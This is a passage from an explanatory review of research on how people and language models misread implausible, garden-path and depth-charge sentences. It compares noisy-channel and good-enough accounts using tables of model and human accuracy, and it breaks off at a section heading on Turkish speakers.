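Passives are useful for comparing this theory with the good-enough account. Ferreira's listeners misinterpreted more than a quarter of implausible passives, which fits her two shortcuts but not a theory in which such a sentence would need two separate slips. The tasks differed, with Ferreira's listeners naming the "do-er" or the "acted-on" and the participants in 2013 answering yes-or-no questions.

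Later experiments complicated the noise model without changing its prediction for English passives. Poppels and Levy found in 2016 that people often reinterpret "The package fell from the floor to the table", although making it plausible by dropping and adding words takes four steps. So readers must also consider that the writer swapped two words. Zhan and colleagues suggest that readers rarely consider swapping two nouns with the main verb between them, because a speaker would notice saying that a ball kicked someone. In a Mandarin passive the verb comes after both nouns, and Mandarin speakers did reinterpret implausible passives more often than implausible actives. But Bader and Meng found few reinterpretations of German passives, whether or not the main verb came between the nouns.

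### ChatGPT and the candle in 2022

In *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, Cai, Duan and colleagues (2023) tested these datives on the 15 December 2022 version of ChatGPT and on Vicuna, a smaller open model. They presented 20 sentences 1,000 times each, with questions such as "Did the daughter receive something/someone?" The table gives the percentage of answers that did not follow the literal meaning.

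| Sentences | ChatGPT | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| All plausible | 3 | 37 |
| All implausible | 74 | 50 |
| All double-object | 47 | 46 |
| All *to*-datives | 29 | 42 |
| Implausible double-object | 92 | 54 |
| Implausible *to*-datives | 56 | 47 |

ChatGPT preferred the plausible reading even more strongly than people do, particularly for double-object datives. Like people, it also reinterpreted sentences more often when the speaker could have left out "to" by mistake than when the speaker could have added it by mistake. This held when Cai and colleagues excluded example sentences from earlier papers, which ChatGPT could have seen in training. Vicuna's differences between the two kinds of dative, and between plausible and implausible sentences, were not statistically reliable. It gave non-literal answers to more than a third of the questions about plausible sentences, so it probably didn't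 understand them well enough for the test to be informative.

The difference between 3 and 74 percent is weaker evidence than it looks. For the question about the daughter, "yes" is the literal answer if the sentence is plausible and the non-literal answer if it is implausible. If all the questions had this form, a model that always answered "yes" would score 0 and 100 percent without reading the sentences. The difference between 92 and 56 percent is more convincing, because a constant preference for "yes" would affect both kinds of implausible dative equally.

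### Longer sentences

Making sentences longer doesn't seem to make readers rely more on plausibility. In *What Makes Language Models Good-enough?*, Asami and Sugawara (2024) created GELP ("good-enough language processing"), a dataset of 7,680 items. It covers eight constructions, including actives, passives and both kinds of dative. GPT-3.5 wrote the plausible sentences, each with a person or animal and a thing. The researchers then swapped the two nouns to make the implausible sentences, so "The boy kicked the ball" became "The ball kicked the boy". The plausible and implausible sentences therefore match more closely than those in CenterBench, which have different vocabularies.

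A third of the items contain only the test sentence. The rest add one or two unrelated clauses, such as "the girl bought the cup", joined by words like "and" or "after". The clauses follow one another without nesting, so the reader can finish each before starting the next.

The researchers first tested 304 English speakers, who had to answer from memory because the sentence disappeared before the question appeared. Three people answered each item, and the majority answer counted. Accuracy fell from 92.8 percent with no extra clause to 86.2 percent with one and 80.9 percent with two. But overall accuracy was only 2.5 points higher on plausible sentences (87.9 percent) than on implausible ones (85.4 percent).

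People were right 96.7 percent of the time when the correct answer was "yes" and 76.5 percent when it was "no". With two extra clauses, accuracy on the "no" questions fell to 67.3 percent. These questions used the same words as the sentence but swapped the roles. Asami and Sugawara conclude that people under load remembered the words without working out their roles in detail. Readers who do this neglect structure, but they don't necessarily rely on plausibility instead.

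Asami and Sugawara trained 24 versions of BERT, an early Google language model far smaller than today's chatbots, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The versions differed in their number of layers (successive stages of processing) and attention heads (components that relate words to one another). The standard version agreed with people's answers most often, 74.3 percent of the time, but several smaller versions came close. The standard version's accuracy fell from 74.1 percent on the shortest items to 65.1 percent on the longest. Emura and Sugawara note in a later paper that extra length lowered accuracy on both plausible and implausible sentences without increasing the influence of plausibility.

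BERT's accuracy depended heavily on the construction. On items where the correct answer was "no", the standard version was right 83.3 percent of the time for active sentences with two nouns, 43.5 percent for passives and 7.0 percent for sentences with three nouns, such as datives. When the second sentence exchanged the roles of the three nouns, BERT almost always accepted that it followed from the first. People scored 85.6 percent on the passives and 66.0 percent on the three-noun sentences. When the researchers added 800 passives and datives to the training material, the model's agreement with people rose to 84.3 percent, so many of its errors evidently came from a lack of suitable examples.

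### Arithmetic between the words

*A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, which Emura and Sugawara published in April 2026, adds a different kind of load. It adapts a psychological test in which people check sums while memorizing words. Emura and Sugawara took the longest GELP items and put a piece of a sum after each word. Treated this way, "The bartender was blended by the cocktail" would begin:

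The 5 bartender + was 6 blended = by x1 the 9 cocktail

The first sum is 5 + 6, and "x1" marks where its answer goes. Each sum had two or three numbers, each between 1 and 30 digits long. A question followed the sentence, such as "Did the bartender blend the cocktail?", where the correct answer is "no". Every model answered under three conditions.

| Task | What the model reads | What the model has to do |
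|---|---|---|
| Single | The sentence | Answer the question |
| Noisy single | The sentence with sums between the words | Ignore the sums and answer the question |
| Dual | The sentence with sums between the words | Solve the sums, then answer the question |

The noisy single task is a control, because the sums make a sentence harder to read even for a model that doesn't solve them. If the plausibility gap is wider in the dual task than in the noisy single task, the distracting text alone can't explain the difference.

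Emura and Sugawara tested for this with a difference-in-differences calculation:

*D* = (plausibility gap in the dual task) − (plausibility gap in the comparison task)

Suppose a model scores 98 percent on plausible sentences and 94 on implausible ones in the noisy task, and 95 and 80 in the dual task. The gap grows from 4 points to 15, so *D* is 11. The researchers calculated *D* twice for each item, once comparing the dual task with the single task and once with the noisy task. They then checked whether *D* was typically above zero using a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the order of the values instead of their exact sizes. The test was one-sided, so it could detect only a wider gap in the dual task.

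#### Which results counted

Emura and Sugawara included only models that could do both tasks. Models had to answer at least 70 percent of questions about implausible sentences correctly when that was their only task, and solve at least 80 percent of the easiest sums. Seven passed: OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3-mini and o4-mini, along with DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3. All date from 2024 or the first half of 2025.

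For each model, the researchers left out any construction on which it scored below 80 percent in the single task. They also left out types of sum that it got wrong more than 40 percent of the time, and every trial with a wrong sum. This stops a model from doing well on the questions by skipping the arithmetic. For example, GPT-4o solved 99 percent of the easiest sums but only 4 percent of those with three 30-digit numbers, so the researchers left out its trials with the 30-digit sums.

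These rules removed both double-object constructions for all seven models. Noisy-channel inference should be most common in such sentences, for example "The mother gave the candle the daughter." The remaining datives all contain "to" or "for", so the experiment can't show whether load affects sentences with a dropped word more than sentences with an added one. The exclusion also means that models two or more years newer than the first ChatGPT still had trouble with double-object sentences even without extra load.

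#### Load for three models, clutter for four

For four of the six remaining constructions, GPT-4o was less accurate on implausible sentences in the dual task than in either of the other tasks. The same was true of o3-mini and o4-mini, but the effect was very small, and their accuracy stayed close to 100 percent throughout. Both are reasoning models, so they could have separated the sentence from the sums before answering.

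GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3 did worse on implausible sentences when sums appeared between the words, and solving the sums made no significant further difference. The results for these models therefore don't separate the effect of load from that of noise. Emura and Sugawara have no explanation for why GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, two models from the same company, fall into different groups.

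The noisy and dual tasks differed in more than the arithmetic. In the dual task, the prompt gave the sums priority over the question about the sentence. A model that followed this instruction might have processed the sentence less thoroughly even if it had plenty of capacity for both. The models also had to write out their sums before answering the question, which put extra text between the sentence and the answer. A fairer comparison would have the models copy the numbers in the noisy task, and would give the number work and the question equal priority.

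It also isn't clear what a language model would run out of. Emura and Sugawara compare the effect to the limits of human working memory, which has to store and process information at the same time. But people forget the beginning of a sentence while they add numbers, whereas a model's prompt still contains every word. Errors in GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini were most common with 30-digit numbers. This could be because harder sums leave less capacity for the sentence, or because longer numbers push the words further apart.

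### When the content words suggest a likely event

Emura and Sugawara counted the implausible sentences that GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini interpreted correctly in the single and noisy tasks but misinterpreted under the extra load of the dual task. The last column of the table shows which models made most of these errors on each construction.

| Construction | Implausible sentence | Content words in order | Do they suggest a likely event? | Frequent errors |
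|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | The cocktail blended the bartender. | cocktail, blend, bartender | No | None |
| Passive | The bartender was blended by the cocktail. | bartender, blend, cocktail | Yes | GPT-4o |
| *To*-dative | The chef sent the friend to the gift. | chef, send, friend, gift | Yes | All three |
| "For" sentence | The uncle bought the nephew for the toy. | uncle, buy, nephew, toy | Yes | All three |
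| Experiencer as subject | The view missed the traveler. | view, miss, traveler | No | None |

The models made most of their errors on sentences whose nouns and verbs, read in order, suggest a plausible event. Emura and Sugawara conclude that under load the models rely on word order and world knowledge, and neglect small words such as "was", "by" and "to". Plausibility alone can't explain the pattern, because "The cocktail blended the bartender" is just as absurd as its passive version, "The bartender was blended by the cocktail". Word order and world knowledge have to favor the same misreading, as they do in Ferreira's explanation of why people misread implausible passives.

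GPT-4o's trouble with passives is hard to explain as noisy-channel inference. A writer would have to add both "was" and "by" by mistake to turn "The bartender blended the cocktail" into "The bartender was blended by the cocktail", and people seldom assume two mistakes. Neglect of small words doesn't fully explain the results of o3-mini and o4-mini either, because they made few errors on passives even though only small words separate these sentences from plausible ones.

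A bias towards "yes" may account for some of the errors, since these three models made more errors when the correct answer was "no". Wrongly answering that the bartender blended the cocktail could reflect either plausibility or a tendency to agree, which psychologists also find in people. Questions whose correct answer is "yes", such as "Was the bartender blended by the cocktail?", are more informative because a tendency to agree would help there. On these questions, all seven models showed a larger plausibility gap in the dual task than in the other two, because they more often denied what the implausible sentence stated, so a bias towards "yes" can't be the whole explanation. Some of these wrong answers may be based on the question alone, since cocktails don't blend bartenders.

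### People with the same sums

Emura and Sugawara also recruited 33 English speakers with university degrees, who read the sentences one word at a time and typed the answers to one-digit sums as they went. After the same exclusions as for the models, 14 people remained.

| | Single | Noisy single | Dual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible sentences, percent correct | 95 | 88 | 82 |
| Implausible sentences, percent correct | 92 | 84 | 75 |
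| Gap in points, before rounding | 2.5 | 3.5 | 6.4 |

The gap is widest in the dual task, but the sample is too small to show that load caused this. Each person had 65 trials, and the exclusion rules removed four of the eight constructions. If the remaining trials were spread evenly, each accuracy figure would be based on at most about 75 answers, and the dual-task gap would have a margin of error of about 13 points either way. Because the sample was so small, Emura and Sugawara ran no statistical tests on these results. They rely on earlier psychological studies for the claim that load makes people depend more on plausibility. Their human test also excluded the "for" sentences, one of the two constructions on which all three OpenAI models made the most errors.

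### A shortcut or a sound inference?

Emura and Sugawara call the shift towards plausible readings "rational inference", although they say they are describing behaviour and leave its cause open. On the good-enough account, the same behaviour would be a shortcut. The description matters because developers might want to remove a shortcut from a model but should keep a sound inference.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a correct answer. Poliak calls interpretations "literal" and "non-literal" instead of "correct" and "incorrect", because a reader who recovers what the speaker meant has understood the speaker, even when the sentence literally means something else. An assistant told to "email the report the manager" should send the report to the manager, so a model that followed the literal meaning would be a worse assistant.

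The plausible reading is much harder to defend for "The guard was handcuffed by the burglar". Writers are unlikely to add "was" and "by" accidentally, so the writer almost certainly meant that the burglar handcuffed the guard. People often write such sentences because the event was unusual, and a model that reversed the roles in a police report would do real damage.

A sound inference about meaning should also take the speaker into account. In *A model of rational interlocutors*, Wu and Cai (2026) do this with a "fidelity" parameter for how reliably a person's words match the intended message. They cite a 2017 experiment in which listeners reinterpreted implausible sentences more often when the speaker had a strong foreign accent. This happened for datives, where only one slip is needed to explain the implausible wording, but not for actives and passives. Researchers could test language models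 by telling them that a sentence comes from a beginner's homework or from a proofread contract. A model that gave the plausible reading equally often in both cases would be using a shortcut.

How people interpret a sentence depends on the task as well as the speaker. In five German experiments, Bader and Meng found that people seldom assumed the writer had swapped two nouns when answering yes-or-no questions, but often did when asked to correct the sentence. People also gave more non-literal answers when implausible sentences were rare. Bader and Meng suggest that this is because readers change how likely they think it is that an implausible sentence is intentional. Experiments with many implausible sentences don't seem to create the whole effect, since Poliak reports non-literal readings of Russian sentences that were entirely plausible and only had an uncommon word order.

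By these standards, the 2022 version of ChatGPT behaved partly like a reader making sound inferences, because it was more willing to assume one dropped word than one added word. GPT-4o under load did not, at least on passives. The prompt for the arithmetic experiment included a solved example in which a refrigerator painted a carpenter and the correct answer was "yes", so the models had good reason to take absurd sentences literally. They also had little reason to suspect a missing word because of the sums, since the prompt explained exactly how the numbers had got there.

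The plausible reading can be defended even in these cases. Gibson and colleagues count the reader's own errors as noise, and a distracted reader who is unsure of their parse does well to give plausibility more weight. Fallback would then be a sound inference about the reader's own reliability. This could also explain why the CenterBench gap grew with depth. Slips by the writer can't easily explain that, since deeper sentences would need more misplaced nouns. Override would be harder to defend, because a reader with a reliable parse has no such reason to doubt it.

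Emura and Sugawara's results don't show whether the models failed to parse the sentences under load or parsed them correctly and then let plausibility override the parse. The models understood the same sentences in the single task, but they may not have parsed them correctly while adding numbers. Researchers could find out by using the extra clauses already in the materials, which are neutral. In "the infantryman saluted the pollster", for example, either person could plausibly have saluted the other. If load made GPT-4o confuse the infantryman with the pollster as often as it reversed the bartender and the cocktail, its parsing had probably failed. If it got the neutral clauses right, it could probably still parse under load, and its errors on the implausible ones would look more like override.

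## Garden-path and depth-charge sentences

"While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods" is short and has no clause nested in the middle, but most readers parse it wrongly at first. They take the deer to be what the man hunted, and have to reparse the sentence when they reach "ran".

| Words read so far | Parse that readers tend to choose |
|---|---|
| While the man hunted | The man is the agent of the hunting. "Hunted" may or may not have a patient. |
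| While the man hunted the deer | The deer is the patient of the hunting. |
| While the man hunted the deer ran | "Ran" needs an agent, and only the deer is available. "Hunted" therefore has no patient. |
| While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods. | The man hunted, and meanwhile the deer ran into the woods. |

Adding a comma after "hunted" or reordering the clauses, as in "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted", would prevent the initial misreading.

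Psychologists test whether readers keep their first parse of "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods" by asking "Did the man hunt the deer?" In 2001, Kiel Christianson and colleagues found that people often answer yes, even though they also understand that the deer ran into the woods. These readers seem to treat "the deer" as both the object of "hunted" and the subject of "ran", which the grammar doesn't allow.

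A "yes" could also come from plausibility, because men do hunt deer. In CenterBench, plausibility pointed to the right answer for half the sentences. Here it points to the answer researchers count as wrong, so it lowers accuracy.

### Structure, plausibility and the verb

Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, varied the possible causes separately. They removed the false start by reordering the clauses, and made the misreading implausible by replacing the deer with a child. They also tested verbs such as "washed", which needs no separate patient because "the boy washed" means he washed himself.

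The researchers released the study in February 2025. They showed each combination of sentence and question to ten people. Each person saw only one test sentence, so nobody could improve with practice. The sentence appeared at two words per second, and people then had five seconds to answer. A late answer counted as wrong. People were right 95.4 percent of the time on simple questions such as "Did the deer run into the woods?" but only 37.0 percent on critical ones such as "Did the man hunt the deer?"

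The table shows accuracy on the critical questions, where the researchers always counted "no" as correct. Each model's figure is the average probability it assigned to "no", as a percentage.

| Sentence type | People | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | o1-mini | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods. | 13.3 | 8.7 | 17.2 | 13.8 | 68.0 |
| The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted. | 19.8 | 15.7 | 12.1 | 34.2 | 43.6 |
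| While the man hunted the child ran into the woods. | 48.0 | 62.0 | 79.2 | 57.3 | 88.9 |
| The child ran into the woods while the man hunted. | 56.0 | 82.7 | 83.3 | 88.0 | 91.6 |
| While the boy washed the dog barked loudly. | 30.4 | 22.3 | 38.4 | 44.2 | 91.7 |
| The dog barked loudly while the boy washed. | 63.7 | 82.5 | 70.8 | 93.3 | 99.2 |

With verbs like "hunted", replacing a plausible patient with an implausible one raised people's accuracy by about 35 points. Reordering the clauses raised it by only 6.5 points for plausible patients, which could be due to chance, and by 8 points for implausible ones. Amouyal and colleagues conclude that plausibility had a stronger effect than structure. With verbs like "washed", however, reordering raised accuracy by 33 points, almost as much as plausibility did with verbs like "hunted".

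Most of the larger models showed the same pattern. OpenAI's o1-preview did best, averaging 78 percent, followed by Google's Gemma-2-27B at 74 percent. The prompts contained four solved examples, none of them garden-path sentences, so the models couldn't copy the answer from a similar case. Asking the models to reason in writing first made no significant difference.

The results for small models are hard to interpret because "no" was the correct answer to every critical question. An early training snapshot of OLMo-7B, an open model, scored about 65 percent on all six sentence types. A later snapshot scored about 7 or 8 percent on all six. The model's general preference for "yes" or "no" had probably changed, and neither score shows how it read the sentences.

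### When "yes" is a reasonable answer

The man in the sentence may have been hunting the deer, or he may have been hunting rabbits. Amouyal and colleagues acknowledge that the accurate answer is "not necessarily". But people and models could answer only yes or no, and the researchers followed earlier experiments in counting "yes" as wrong.

A reader can parse the sentence correctly and still answer yes. If a man is hunting while a deer runs into the woods, he is probably hunting the deer, since the writer would otherwise have had little reason to mention the two events together. The reader can infer this from the situation without treating "the deer" as the grammatical object of "hunted".

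The reordered sentence suggests how common this inference is. In "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted", no noun follows "hunted", so the word order doesn't lead readers to take "the deer" as its object. People still answered "no" only 19.8 percent of the time. Most of the "yes" answers to the garden-path version would probably have occurred without the garden path.

The results for individual verbs fit this explanation. Amouyal and colleagues measured how often each verb takes an object on Wikipedia. The rate ranged from about 10 percent for "sail" to 78 percent for "explore". If people said "yes" mainly because they had attached the following noun to the verb, verbs that usually take an object should have caused many more errors. But this rate correlated only weakly with people's accuracy, at 0.19 or less.

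A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, helps separate inference from misparsing. Suppose that the errors on the reordered sentence come from inference and other causes unrelated to the garden path, and that these causes are equally common for both versions. Among the remaining readers, let *m* be the share who keep the wrong parse of the garden-path version. Then:

*m* = 1 − (accuracy on the garden-path version ÷ accuracy on the reordered version)

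| Estimated share keeping the wrong parse | People | GPT-4 | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible patient ("hunted the deer") | 33% | 45% | None |
| Implausible patient ("hunted the child") | 14% | 25% | 3% |
| Verb complete without a patient ("washed the dog") | 52% | 73% | 8% |

By this estimate, the wrong parse persisted fairly often in people and in GPT-4, even though inference caused most of the errors on the deer sentences. A plausible patient seems to make this more likely. The human estimates for the deer and the child are too imprecise to establish that difference, because each accuracy figure comes from 450 answers and small changes in accuracy change *m* a lot.

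There is little sign of misparsing in o1-preview. It did better on the garden-path version of the deer sentences (68.0 percent) than on the reordered version (43.6 percent), so the garden path can't have caused its errors. Perhaps the unusual sentence made it answer more literally. Christianson and colleagues published 24 of the 45 original deer-type sentences in 2001, so o1-preview may also have seen some of them in training.

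*Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (Ding, 2026) keeps the clauses in the same order and changes only the punctuation. Open models with up to 70 billion parameters answered "yes" much more often after the garden-path sentence than after the same sentence with a comma. The difference was larger when the deer had a longer description, such as "the deer that was brown and graceful", which prolongs the wrong parse. Since a comma doesn't change how likely the man is to be hunting the deer, these models' extra "yes" answers probably came from the wrong parse.

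### Why "washed" is a better test

The sentence "While the boy washed the dog barked loudly" mostly avoids the scoring problem. "Washed" without an object normally means "washed himself", so answering "yes" to "Did the boy wash the dog?" contradicts what the sentence means.

These verbs provide the clearest evidence that garden paths misled the models of 2023 and 2024. GPT-4 scored 82.5 percent on the reordered sentences and 22.3 percent on the garden-path versions, while GPT-4o-mini scored 100 and 23.1 percent. Both models could evidently interpret "washed" correctly when it came at the end of the sentence, but not when another noun came right after it.

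A few items allow a reasonable "yes" even with verbs of this kind, which include "flooded" and "lit", although Amouyal and colleagues consider "no" unambiguously correct for them. A reader of "While the match lit the fire warmed the children" could easily conclude that the match lit the fire, and a river that flooded beside a valley may well have flooded the valley. Removing such items would give a more accurate estimate of misparsing.

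More seriously, the researchers never varied plausibility with these verbs. All their "washed" sentences have a plausible patient, so the 35-point effect of plausibility comes entirely from sentences where "yes" is a reasonable inference. The effect shows that people and models use world knowledge when they answer, but not that they use it to choose a parse. To test that, researchers could compare the dog sentence with "While the boy washed the volcano erupted". If models made far more errors with the dog sentence, plausibility would probably be affecting the parse.

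### Paraphrases and pictures

Amouyal and colleagues also had models split each sentence in two, which gives better evidence about the parse. The correct result is "The man hunted. The deer ran into the woods." A model that kept the wrong parse might write "The man hunted the deer. The deer ran into the woods." A program marked an answer wrong if "deer" and "hunted" appeared in the same sentence.

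Nearly all models split more than 90 percent of the reordered sentences correctly, regardless of the verb and the patient. Many of the same models usually answered "yes" when asked whether the man hunted the deer, even though they had not made the deer the object of "hunted" when they split the sentence. A model that parsed the sentence correctly and then inferred that the man hunted the deer would produce this pattern. But the reordered sentences are easy to split, because a model only has to cut them at "while".

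To split the garden-path version, a model has to decide where the first clause ends. Every model did worse on these sentences than on the reordered ones, so the garden path affected the parse, or at least the parse shown in the answer. The easiest garden-path sentences were those with an implausible patient, so plausibility made a difference even when the task was to restate the sentence.

Amouyal and colleagues suggest that "The man hunted the child" may be too unlikely for the models to write. If so, a model could parse the child as the one being hunted and still leave the child out of the first sentence, so its good score wouldn't reflect a better parse. In this test, as in CenterBench, a fallback on plausibility would look the same as an override.

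Models that gave a higher probability to the correct answer also tended to paraphrase correctly. Given one sentence that a model paraphrased correctly and one that it didn't, the model gave the correct answer to the question a higher probability on the first about 70 percent of the time, averaged over the models. Chance would be 50 percent. Amouyal and colleagues call this strong prediction, but the two tests still disagree on many sentences.

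The researchers then gave the sentences to DALL-E 3, an OpenAI image generator, and sorted the pictures by hand. The table gives the percentage of pictures that showed the misreading, such as a man hunting a deer while it ran.

| Type of sentence | Garden-path version | Reordered version |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible patient | 80.0 | 75.6 |
| Implausible patient | 40.0 | 17.8 |
| Verb complete without a patient | 75.0 | 20.8 |

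For the deer sentences, the order of the clauses made little difference. It is hard to draw a man hunting without suggesting what he is hunting, and a hunter shown near a running deer seems to be hunting it. For sentences like the one about the dog, the misreading was more than three times as common in the garden-path version. This matches the results from the questions, where the garden path had its clearest effect on verbs like "washed". Three other image generators produced pictures too poor to analyse.

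### GPT-5 and seven difficult structures

In October 2025, Amouyal and colleagues released the larger study that includes the depth-2 results for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 described earlier. It covers seven sentence structures and 31 models, and appeared in July 2026 at ACL, a major computational linguistics conference. The study pairs each difficult sentence with an easier version. For example, it pairs "The chef hired last month worked overtime", in which someone hired the chef, with "The chef which was hired last month worked overtime".

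Reasoning can't be turned off completely in OpenAI's GPT-5, so the researchers compared low and high reasoning effort. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The results for the easier versions are also at low effort.

| Difficult sentence | Question and scored answer | People | GPT-5, easier version | GPT-5, low effort | GPT-5, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods. | Did the man hunt the deer? No | 13.3 | 27 | 32 | 87 |
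| The policeman saw the lights were off. | Did the policeman see the lights? No | 29.7 | 53 | 45 | 92 |
| The complex houses married soldiers. | Are there complex houses? No | 18.5 | 80 | 45 | 81 |
| The chef hired last month worked overtime. | Did the chef hire someone? No | 41.7 | 98 | 65 | 94 |
| The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat. | Who did the student like? The teacher | 32.3 | 95 | 98 | 98 |
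| The banker that the barber praised climbed the mountain. | Did the barber climb the mountain? No | 36.9 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| No head injury is too trivial to be ignored. | Can you ignore head injuries? Yes | 28.0 | 94 | 83 | 82 |

The first four rows are garden-path sentences. In the third, "the complex" is the agent and "houses" is the verb, but readers tend to take "complex houses" as an adjective and a noun. At low effort, GPT-5 averaged 46.8 percent on these four types and 93.7 percent on the other three structures. High effort raised its score by between 29 and 55 points on each garden-path type and barely changed its scores on the other structures.

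The average of 46.8 percent understates how well GPT-5 parsed the sentences. It averaged only 64.5 percent on the easier versions, which have no garden path. The garden path therefore lowered its average by about 18 points, and most of the other errors must have had a different cause.

Inference is the likely cause for the first two types. GPT-5 did slightly better on the garden-path sentence about the deer than on its reordered version. A policeman who saw that the lights were off very probably saw the lights, so "yes" is at least as good an answer as "no". Other sentences of this type are clearer, such as "The president declared war was not an option", from which nobody could reasonably infer that the president declared war. Reporting accuracy separately for such sentences would show how much of the difficulty was real rather than the result of reasonable inference.

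The sentences about the complex and the chef are much better evidence of misparsing. GPT-5's accuracy was 35 points lower on the first than on its easier version, and 33 points lower on the second than on its easier version. A reader has no good reason to infer that a newly hired chef hired someone else. GPT-5 evidently still misparsed some short sentences at low effort.

High reasoning effort seems to have had two effects on GPT-5. It probably removed most of the misparses of the chef sentences, since accuracy rose to 94 percent, close to the 98 percent GPT-5 had scored on the easier versions at low effort. Accuracy on the deer sentences also rose, from 32 to 87 percent, but better parsing can't explain that, because at low effort GPT-5 had scored only 27 percent even on the versions without a garden path. More reasoning probably made it stop inferring that the man hunted the deer and answer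 only from what the sentence states.

Reasoning helped other models less. OpenAI's o3 gained between 2 and 21 points on the four garden-path types, and several small models got worse. Qwen-0.6B, one of Alibaba's smallest models, lost at least 28 points on each type.

Scores on the deer sentences also depend on the test. GPT-4o scored 17 percent on the 45 deer-type garden paths in the February study and 42 percent on the same sentences in the October study. The prompts contained different solved examples, and OpenAI may have updated the model in between, so comparing models within one study is safer than comparing scores across the two.

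No one appears to have published results on these questions for closed models released in 2026. Amouyal and colleagues didn't test Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, and Ding tested only open models. GPT-5's results at high effort suggest that a strong reasoning model can already handle most of these sentences and that the low-effort scores understate what current models can do.

### Is the difference due to memory?

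Amouyal and colleagues suggest that models find garden-path sentences harder than the other structures because models have more working memory than people. More memory should help with the nested sentence about the student and the teacher, which requires a reader to keep several nouns in mind. It should also help with the sentence about the barber, where people may confuse the banker and the barber because both are occupations. It doesn't obviously help with a garden-path sentence, which requires the reader to discard a wrong interpretation.

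The researchers call this a conjecture and leave it for future work to test. Ding later found evidence that fits its second half. In open models, a garden-path sentence leaves a trace of the abandoned parse, which makes the models more likely to use a similar structure afterwards. Models, like people, may therefore have difficulty discarding an interpretation. But sentences that left a stronger trace didn't produce more "yes" answers, so the trace doesn't explain the errors on the comprehension questions.

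Other results don't fit the conjecture well. The instruction-tuned version of Meta's Llama-3.2-11B scored 65.7 percent on garden-path sentences and 54.3 percent on the other structures, the reverse of GPT-5's pattern. The models tested on CenterBench also made many errors on deeply nested sentences, even though the prompt contained the whole sentence. The nested questions in the October study were probably easier, since a model could answer them by position.

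The scoring, rather than memory, may explain much of the difference. "Yes" is a reasonable answer to many of the garden-path questions, while nobody could reasonably infer that the barber climbed the mountain. Amouyal and colleagues also compared difficult sentences with their easier versions. A model usually did better on the easier version unless it was so weak that it failed on both or so strong that it succeeded on both. The deer sentences fitted this pattern worst, and the researchers attribute the exceptions to the small difference that people show between the two versions. That difference may be small because the question measures inference more than parsing.

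A fair test of the conjecture would use only garden-path questions with one defensible answer and would vary how much a reader has to remember. The conjecture would gain support if models had trouble with short garden-path sentences but not with long sentences that have no false start.

### "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored"

Most people take "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored" to mean that nobody should ignore a head injury, however trivial, but its literal meaning is the opposite. The psychologists Peter Wason and Shuli Reich discussed it in 1979, and linguists call sentences like it depth-charge sentences. They aren't about who did what to whom, but they set structure against plausibility even more directly than garden-path sentences do. The literal and plausible readings of the head-injury sentence contradict each other, whereas the garden-path sentence about the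 deer leaves open whether the man hunted it.

The literal meaning is easier to see in a sentence with the same structure. "No car is too old to be repaired" means that people can repair any car, however old. In the same way, a head injury that is too trivial to be ignored would be one that people can't ignore because it is so trivial. If no head injury is like that, people can ignore any head injury, however trivial.

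The sentence is odd as well as implausible. Being old is a reason not to repair a car, but being trivial is a reason to ignore an injury. Most people take the sentence to mean "No head injury is too trivial to be treated", which would make sense. A reader who replaces "ignored" with "treated" may be correcting a likely mistake, as noisy-channel inference would predict.

*Can Language Models Be Tricked by Language Illusions?* (2023) explains that to understand a depth-charge sentence, a reader has to process multiple negations, reason with knowledge about the world and know how "too … to" relates to similar constructions such as "enough to". The paper predicted that language models would have trouble with these sentences because earlier research had found that models handle negation poorly.

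By 2025, stronger models followed the literal meaning much more often than people did. In the October study, the literal answer to the question "Can you ignore head injuries?" was "yes".

| | People | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | o3 | GPT-5, low effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth-charge sentence, percent correct | 28 | 32 | 63 | 64 | 83 |
| Easier version, percent correct | – | 78 | 99 | 100 | 94 |

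The easier version, "Every head injury is severe enough to be ignored", is just as implausible but doesn't contain "no" or "too". GPT-4.1 answered almost all questions about the easier versions correctly, so an implausible meaning alone didn't stop it from answering literally. It had trouble when the meaning was implausible and the structure was also hard to work out, as the models did on deeply nested sentences. This fits fallback better than a general tendency to override structure, though it doesn't rule out override on difficult sentences.

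GPT-5's 83 percent is probably a real improvement. GPT-5 correctly answered "no" to every question like the one about the barber, so it wasn't just agreeing with whatever it read. A preference for "yes" would raise the score if all the questions had the same form, which may be why Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, scored 80 percent. That model did badly on the garden-path questions, where the scored answer was "no".

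The wording of the question makes the remaining errors hard to interpret. "Can you ignore head injuries?" sounds like a request for medical advice, so a model could understand the sentence literally and still answer "no" because that is the safe answer. Researchers could avoid this by asking "According to the sentence, can people ignore head injuries?" They could also check whether a model can handle the negations at all by testing it on sentences like the one about the car, in which structure and plausibility agree.

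More reasoning raised o3's accuracy by 8 points but didn't help GPT-5, which scored 82 percent at high effort and 83 percent at low effort. When GPT-5 erred, it may have worked out the literal meaning but rejected it as something the writer couldn't have intended, which many human readers would consider sensible.

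## Ambiguous sentences in which models underuse plausibility

Grammar sometimes leaves open who did what, and plausibility is then the reader's best guide. In "The bodyguard of the model who ran away from reporters was very strong", either the bodyguard or the fashion model may have run away. The fashion model is the better guess, because famous people avoid reporters more often than their bodyguards do. The grammar ruled out the likelier event in CenterBench's implausible sentences, but here it allows both readings, so a language model that generally prefers meaning to structure should do well.

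Linguists call this choice relative-clause attachment. The clause "who ran away from reporters" has high attachment if it describes the bodyguard, the noun higher in a diagram of the sentence's structure, and low attachment if it describes the fashion model. When no other cue favors either reading, English speakers usually choose low attachment, while earlier studies found a preference for high attachment in Japanese, Korean and Russian.

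### Turkish speakers and three language models

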